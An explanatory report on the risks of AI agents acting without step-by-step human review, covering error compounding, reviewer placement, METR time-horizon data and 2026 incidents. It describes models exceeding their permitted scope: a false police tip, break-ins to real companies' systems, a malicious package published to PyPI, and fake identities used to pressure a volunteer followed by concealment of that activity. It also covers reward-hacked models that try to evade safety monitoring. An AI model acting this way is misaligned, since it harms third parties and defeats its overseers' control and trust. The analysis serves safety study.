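# Autonomous AI systems acting at scale without step-by-step human review: how the risk differs from AI-assisted work

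## What changes when an AI system acts instead of drafting

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. When they first came into wide use, most people used them as chatbots. A person typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Developers have since connected these models to other software, so a model can now send the email it has written, run its own code or change a record in a company's database. This makes the model more useful because nobody has to carry its output from one program to the next, but it also removes the step where a person would have read that output before it took effect.

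A model connected in this way is commonly called an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes how the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats, choosing its own route to the goal. Ordinary automation, such as a payroll script, can also change thousands of records with nobody watching, but a programmer sets its steps beforehand and can test them, whereas an agent's steps are decided during the run.

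A tool call is a request that an agent makes to another program. To arrange a meeting, an agent might make one call to read a calendar, another to reserve a room and a third to email the participants. The tool call is the smallest action that an operator can log, check or block, so most safeguards and measurements work at that level. An unattended run is a stretch of work in which an agent makes many tool calls without a person approving each one.

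Some actions matter far more than others because their effects are harder to undo. Reading a calendar changes nothing, and a mistaken room booking takes a minute to cancel. An irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting files that have no backup, is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable effort or loss. Effort and loss are part of the definition because irreversibility is rarely absolute. A company can write to ten thousand customers to retract a false notice, but some of them will already have acted on it.

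### Three working arrangements

How people divide the work with an AI system determines who can see a mistake before it has an effect. Three arrangements are enough to show when someone could catch an error, though researchers have proposed finer scales of autonomy.

In the oldest arrangement, the AI system drafts and a person acts. For example, a lawyer asks for a letter, reads it, corrects it and sends it. The lawyer can catch errors before signing, and until then deleting the draft undoes them completely. People do send AI-written text that they have barely skimmed, but every draft still goes to someone who can review it and usually knows what it is for.

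Under step-by-step review, the agent acts only after a person has approved each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default. The reviewer still sees the error before it takes effect, but in a less convenient form. Each step appears separately, as a line of code or a database command, and the reviewer often can't see where the sequence is heading. People who have to approve many requests, most of them harmless, also tend to pay less attention to each one (approval fatigue).

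In an unattended run, no person sees an action before it takes effect. A second model or a fixed rule may check the action first, and the agent may stop to ask a question. If neither prevents a mistake, the first person who can notice it is the one it affects, such as the customer who gets the wrong email or the colleague who opens the altered file. The operator learns of it from a complaint or the logs, if at all.

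In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a harmless run of this kind. He asked Claude Code to work out why an unwanted scrollbar appeared, suggested that it look at the program's dependencies, and left his desk. When he came back a few minutes later, he saw his computer open a window in his everyday browser and navigate to the faulty dialog. He had not told the agent to control a browser or thought it could do so in that way, and he found out what it was doing by watching it happen.

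### The Philadelphia police tip

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the same point with a more harmful action. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

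On 18 July the test reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved killing as if it were a witness. It wrote that it might have information and claimed to remember a person "matching the description" near the street mentioned on the page, although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

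The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never went to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The company notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on 8 October, according to a note in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists it among sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The police, who had known nothing about the case until Anthropic told them, called the delay unacceptable.

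Anthropic says the model was probably producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the model had been given a page with a tip form and told to invent a task and perform it. In a chat window, the same made-up witness statement would have been a draft that harmed nobody. Under step-by-step review, someone would have been asked to approve sending it to a police department and would very likely have refused. The risk was different here because the model could submit the form itself, without anyone reviewing the text first.

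The gap in the instructions matters for the same reason. Whoever writes a list of prohibitions has to foresee what might go wrong, and this list covered the obvious dangers of giving a model web access. A false tip costs no money and needs no account, and whether it counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement. A person reading the output would settle such questions, usually without noticing, but in an unattended run the model settles them. According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of its failures. The company adds that ambiguous tasks arise every day in real use, so it also relies on training and automated classifiers. Better instructions would help, but they can't be expected to cover everything.

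Fortune reports that in a second case from the same disclosure, a Claude model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. The assigned task was closer to drafting, since the model was supposed to fill in the forms and then stop, but it had the ability to submit them. When only instructions limit an agent to drafting, it can start acting in the middle of a task, whereas an agent without the technical means to submit a form can't do so however it interprets its instructions.

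The Philadelphia tip caused almost no damage, and one incident cannot show how often such things happen, but it is good evidence about detection. A spam mark, not an Anthropic safeguard, kept the tip from investigators. The company that ran the test had full access to its own records and still took ten weeks to find a single bad action in them.

### A formula for expected loss

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the sources of risk apart:

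expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody stops it in time × loss that cannot be undone

"In time" means before the damage becomes permanent. For a message, that is before it is sent, and for a deleted file it may be any time until the backup expires. In the Philadelphia case, the third factor was close to one, and the loss stayed small only because the fourth factor happened to be small.

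The formula shows why an agent can be riskier than a drafting assistant even if the underlying model is the same or better. In an invented example, an employee reads 50 AI drafts a day, 2% of which contain a serious error, and catches nine errors out of ten, so one error gets through every ten working days. An agent takes 5,000 actions a day with an error rate of 0.2%, and an automated check stops half of the errors, so five get through every day, fifty times as many. The more accurate system does more damage unless its typical error is also much easier to repair. It often is, since many of those 5,000 actions will be trivial, so the last factor in the formula deserves as much attention as the error rate.

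Multiplying four averages together can mislead badly, however, because the factors are not independent. The actions that an agent is most likely to get wrong may well be the ones that a checker finds hardest to judge and the ones that cost most when they fail. Suppose that 1,000 actions divide as follows:

| | Routine actions | Delicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that an action is wrong | 1% | 20% |
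| Chance that nobody stops it in time | 10% | 80% |
| Loss that cannot be undone | $10 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss for the group | $9.90 | $8,000 |

The true expected loss is about $8,010, nearly all of it from ten actions. Averaging each factor over all 1,000 actions first gives an error rate of 1.19%, a miss rate of 10.7% and a loss of $59.90 per error. Multiplying these averages by the number of actions gives an expected loss of about $76, roughly a hundredth of the true figure. The formula is exact only if the miss rate is measured among wrong actions and the loss among wrong actions that nobody stopped. In practice, it is safer to calculate the loss separately for each kind of action.

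An expected loss is an average, so even a correct one can hide rare large losses. Suppose one firm's agent causes $10,000 of small, steady damage a year, while another firm's agent has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The first firm can budget for its losses and learn from them, but the second will most likely go decades without a loss and may conclude that its agent is safe.

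### How much autonomy people grant

Real values for these factors are scarce. The best public data on the first and third come from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access Claude, and on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so it had Claude label each tool call for risk, autonomy and signs of human involvement.

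By these labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic calls these numbers reassuring but warns that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

The three totals are reassuring up to a point. In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the totals alone are not enough to work out how many of those happened with no human involved. If humans were just as likely to be involved in irreversible actions as in any others, the number would be a little over 2,000. If people watch irreversible steps more closely, as one would hope, it would be lower. The percentage is also measured per call, not per task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of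 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely are not spread evenly, but a large share of tasks could still include an irreversible action even though few calls are irreversible.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Anthropic found that a person was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. The share of calls with no person involved therefore rises from 13% to 33%. The study suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom. Agents presumably make more mistakes on these harder tasks, where people are less often involved, which is the dependence between factors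 that the table above illustrates.

In Claude Code, a turn lasts until the agent finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months of the study, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product itself contributed to it alongside the models' abilities.

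Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. For comparison, it cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic notes that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the model spends on it. A 50% success rate is also a low bar when the failed attempts happen on live systems.

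Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each action to supervising the work and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is reasonable, but the study also mentions that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction anyway. Supervision of this sort works well for programming, where a person can test the result and revert a bad change before release. It would have done little to stop the Philadelphia tip, because the form was sent before anyone could have interrupted.

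An agent can also restrain itself by pausing to ask the user a question. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and it pauses more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The most common reason for a pause is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% are requests for approval before an action.

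All these numbers come from one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently or have different users. Nearly half of the API calls concern software engineering, so the data are weak evidence about medicine or finance. Claude assigned the labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none but rarely missed real involvement, so the 73% is an upper bound. In other ways the data may overstate the risk, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and some of the most alarming calls were probably security tests. The analysis of typical uses also leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, which would include any unusual and dangerous deployment. The data end in early 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model in Willison's anecdote.

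For unattended runs, the most important limitation of the API data is that they consist of single tool calls, which Anthropic could not reliably link into sessions. If an agent misreads a folder name in its third call and deletes the wrong folder in its fortieth, the sample may contain only one of those calls, or both with nothing to connect them.

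## How errors build up over steps nobody reviews

An agent that gets 99 out of 100 steps right is dependable enough for a short job, but much less so for a long unattended run, which has many more steps where a single error can spoil the result.

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and suppose that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, the chance of getting two right is (1 − e) × (1 − e), and for n steps:

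chance of an error-free run = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With a 1% error rate per step, a run of 100 steps finishes without an error only about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows runs only ten times as long at the same risk. People who give a more accurate model longer tasks can therefore end up with as many runs containing errors as before.

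### Where to put the reviewer

Suppose an agent does 100 steps of work with a 1% error rate. A reviewer catches 80% of faulty work and never rejects good work, and the agent redoes rejected work until it passes.

If the reviewer looks only at the end, 36.6% of attempts are clean and pass. The other 63.4% are faulty, and the reviewer misses a fifth of those (12.7% of all attempts). So 49.3% of attempts pass, and about 74% of the accepted results (36.6 / 49.3) are clean. The agent needs 2.03 attempts on average, or 203 steps, for each accepted result.

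A checkpoint could instead follow every ten steps. A batch of ten is clean 90.4% of the time, and 97.9% of the batches that pass review are clean. All ten accepted batches are clean about 81% of the time. A rejection then means redoing ten steps instead of 100, so the total is only about 108 steps.

| Review | Clean results | Steps of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| Once, at the end | 74% | 203 |
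| After every ten steps | 81% | 108 |
| After every step | 82% | 101 |

In this example, a checkpoint every ten steps is a better choice than step-by-step review. Reviewing every step gains one percentage point, because the reviewer still misses a fifth of the errors, and it requires about 100 decisions instead of 11. Approval fatigue would probably also push the catch rate below 80%.

All of this assumes that the agent can redo rejected work, as it can with drafts but not with many actions. Review at the end prevents harm only if nothing takes effect before it. If each of the 100 steps sends an invoice, customers have all of them before the review starts. A checkpoint after every ten invoices limits the damage to ten, but only approval before sending prevents it.

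### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every error as permanent, but agents repair many of their own errors. When a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of a clean result after 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 model with 32 runs of a later one, and found the later model markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the unsuccessful action. The comparison was qualitative, so it gives no repair rate for the formula.

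A system can repair a mistake only if there is some sign of it, and it cannot undo an irreversible action. Repair therefore improves the final result more than it reduces the damage along the way. A test that scores only the final result gives full marks to a run with ten repaired mistakes, even if some of those mistakes would have hurt someone on a live system.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 90 of the 100 steps have an error rate of 0.1% and the other ten have 9.1%, which keeps the average at 1%. The chance of a clean run barely changes (35%), but nearly all the risk now comes from ten steps. A reviewer who checks only those ten, with the same 80% catch rate, gets clean results about 75% of the time, which is close to the result of reviewing everything at the end. This requires knowing in advance which ten steps to check, which is difficult.

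Finally, errors cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will make many mistakes, while one that has understood it may make none. If half of all runs have an error rate of 0.1% and half have 1.9%, the average is again 1%, but 53% of runs finish without an error instead of 37%. The formula overestimates how many runs fail here, but each failed run contains more errors on average.

### METR's time horizons

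The best-known data on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer come from METR, which times skilled professionals on software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to each agent's success rate against the time humans need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

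METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the work-week figure, but METR's headline numbers are usually 50% horizons, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

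Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In METR's original paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. If that ratio still holds and GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be roughly seven to ten hours.

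The figures for long tasks are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking that estimate literally. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

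Agents also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly easy to score. In OpenAI's internal data, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converts scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The direction of the gap is believable, since Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met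 the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

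The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. If the model behind these predictions were right, it would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

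Later data fit the model of constant risk per minute less well. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but the measured horizon is 25 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, the longer tasks would be much harder.

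Success rates on tasks of the same length also vary far more than a single half-life implies. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. This variation also undermines the rule of redoing work until it passes, because on a task that the agent always gets wrong, a reviewer who misses one fault in five will accept a faulty version after five attempts on average.

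Ord changed his mind in 2026, after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves that allowed the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. In the best fits, the risk fell, so Ord concluded that agents probably have no half-life and become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

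For example, suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 5%. At the start, the average risk is 2.55% per minute. After an hour, agents have failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so most surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average risk is down to 0.33%. The average fell even though the risk within each task stayed constant, and Zhao proves that it can fall even when the risk within each task rises.

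### Why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to unattended use

Someone who plans to leave an agent alone with customer records needs to know how long a task it can complete at least 99% of the time, and METR doesn't measure that. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 50% and 80% horizons is unreliable because curves that look similar at those success rates diverge at higher ones. For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while the type of curve METR fits gives about 12 minutes if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

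Even a reliable 99% time horizon would not measure how much damage the failures do. An agent that gives up and reports that it is stuck gets the same score as one that deletes the wrong database. An operator could tolerate the first kind of failure in half of all runs if the agent did nothing irreversible before giving up. For unattended use, the share of runs that cause lasting damage matters more than the share that fail.

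### Experiments on errors within a run

Zhao also used METR's repeated runs to examine whether risk rises or falls during a task. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of falling risk, and for the five most capable models in METR's older data set, they pointed to rising risk. This interpretation holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. METR's data can't show whether this is true because they record only how each run ended, so Zhao tested it in four experiments with preregistered main analyses.

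The task was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model got a starting value and two lists of numbers, and at each step it multiplied the current value by an entry from the first list and added an entry from the second, so Zhao could check every step. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of its 48-step version. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

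The effect recurred in every experiment, each of which used new chains. It ranged from about 10 to 16 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and was 32 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. In one experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. The longer lists in the prompt explained most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

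The risk of an error also rose within the long runs. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the actual chance was on average about 50 percentage points lower. Zhao then gave the model the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new task. The failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of a short task.

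In the checkpoint example, then, assuming a constant 1% error rate may make long runs look more reliable than they are and understate the benefit of stopping partway. That benefit depends on restarting from a value that someone has verified, and the experiment can't separate the effect of shorter lists from that of clearing the model's earlier reasoning. The evidence is also limited to two small models, neither of which used tools, received error messages or had any other feedback that would help a real agent correct itself. Zhao notes that Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found models less accurate on independent subtasks when they combined several in one request, so the effect probably isn't limited to these chains. Its size for a leading model with tools is still unknown.

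### Wrong early decisions

In Zhao's chains, a wrong value at step 5 usually makes every later value wrong, even if the model does the rest of the arithmetic perfectly. The same problem is harder to see in real tasks. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of former customers. At its third step, the agent defines a former customer as anyone who has not logged in for a year, but some current customers pay by annual invoice and never log in. The agent compiles the list, confirms that the totals match, deletes the records, including those of current customers, and writes an accurate summary of what it did.

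This run contains one error, which the formula counts once, but each later deletion adds to the loss. A random slip, such as deleting one wrong record out of 500, harms one customer and may stand out because it doesn't fit the rest. But when the definition is wrong, a reviewer who compares step 60 with the agent's list will find that they agree, because both rest on the same mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to go back to the company's original request and ask what "former customer" meant. The assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of faulty work is therefore too generous for errors of this kind, though Zhao's experiments don't show by how much, because they measure only up to the first error.

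The agent has no more reason than the reviewer to doubt the definition. Its later steps succeed, so no error message prompts a repair, and if it checks its work against its notes, it will find the definition recorded there as fact. A similar early false belief also contributed to incidents where agents undergoing cyber-security evaluations acted against real systems. The tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run suggest that an agent that misreads a request once may well misread it the same way next time, so running the task again may not help.

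Evenly spaced checkpoints are therefore not the best use of a reviewer's time. In the deletion example, one question after the third step, when the agent has chosen its definition but has not yet deleted anything, would be more useful than a dozen later checks that the deletions match the list.

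## When the agent's own judgement is the only check

To catch the mistake about former customers, a reviewer had to know something the company never wrote down. Reviewers also know which actions a task doesn't permit. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to get last year's figures from a colleague who is on holiday. The assistant won't log in with the colleague's password, even though that would produce the figures and nobody has forbidden it. A reviewer would reject the same idea if an agent proposed it. In an unattended run, the model has to recognise on its own that the task doesn't permit such an action.

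An agent's judgement can fail in four ways. The agent may misread its situation, for instance by taking a live database for a test copy. It may fill a gap in its instructions badly, as in the Philadelphia case. It may run into an obstacle, such as a login page, and find a way round it instead of stopping. Or it may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Better information helps with the first problem and clearer instructions help with the second, but neither reliably stops an agent that recognises an obstacle and carries on regardless, or one that acts on its own aims.

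Much of the public evidence on these failures comes from cyber-security tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at a test. In six runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

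All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside partner, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally block cyber-attacks. Each run involved at least ten hours of work with no human intervention.

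Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, all against one company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag on the intended target. It then came across the real company's website and attacked it, downloading users' data and deleting an account. It noticed that the site and its users were real but assumed that they were part of the exercise.

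Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The package stayed online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's database.

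After 24 hours, the test environment shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, tested at length whether what it saw was real, and concluded that it was seeing a replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped without being told to.

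| Model | Signs that the target was real | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A working website with real users | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |
| Mythos 5 | Real web domains, protection against bots | The whole internet was simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | At first a replica, later a real company | Stopped once it recognised the company |

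Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But that ratio is a poor measure of the models' judgement, because in most runs the model presumably never encountered a real outside system.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure. It had given its models false information, and they had acted on it. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped.

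A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor containment but also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A longer assessment on 9 September called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also admitted there that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

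The September assessment relies heavily on experiments with modified transcripts. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it and had the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought its surroundings were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it less likely to act. Researchers added such signs at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%.

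When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model could also recognise subtler evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the run's outputs one at a time and judged 79% of those outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly described its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

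Another experiment suggests why long runs make this worse. The researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A rule given at the start might still keep a bad plan from forming, which the experiment didn't test, but operators shouldn't count on one early instruction to stop a plan already under way.

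Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. Extra proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model went on to interact with the company's site (about 69% of continuations without it and 67% with it), unsurprisingly, since the model already knew the company was real. A notice on the site saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. In this case, the model mainly filled a gap in its instructions badly, and a sentence about which systems it could attack would probably have prevented the incident.

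The internal research model looks less reassuring than it did in July. When researchers replayed the moment when it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But its decisions may well be correlated, and Anthropic points out that it could then continue indefinitely.

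These experiments have weaknesses. The replays start from transcripts that may already contain bad behaviour, which could encourage more of it, and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. The main finding still seems sound to me in substance. Mythos 5 kept going when the evidence changed, and the false information that led the models into these situations doesn't explain why.

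### A fourth incident and a British case

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The model was right to try to stop and the set-up should have let it, but the model could have refrained from attacking anyone even while the command was blocked.

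The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which false information about the internet can't explain. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

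In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The British case is worse in this respect, because Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

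AISI's set-up contributed too. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

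### Training that rewards cheating

Anthropic suspects that part of the problem lies in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some training tasks contain flaws that let the model collect the reward without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Others are impossible to complete honestly. A model that trains on many such tasks may learn that success matters more than the rules.

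To test this, researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. According to Anthropic, the resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models behaved less badly.

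The September assessment includes a similar comparison. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's July incident, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit rewards attacked the outside company in 38% of runs, and eight ordinary Claude models never did.

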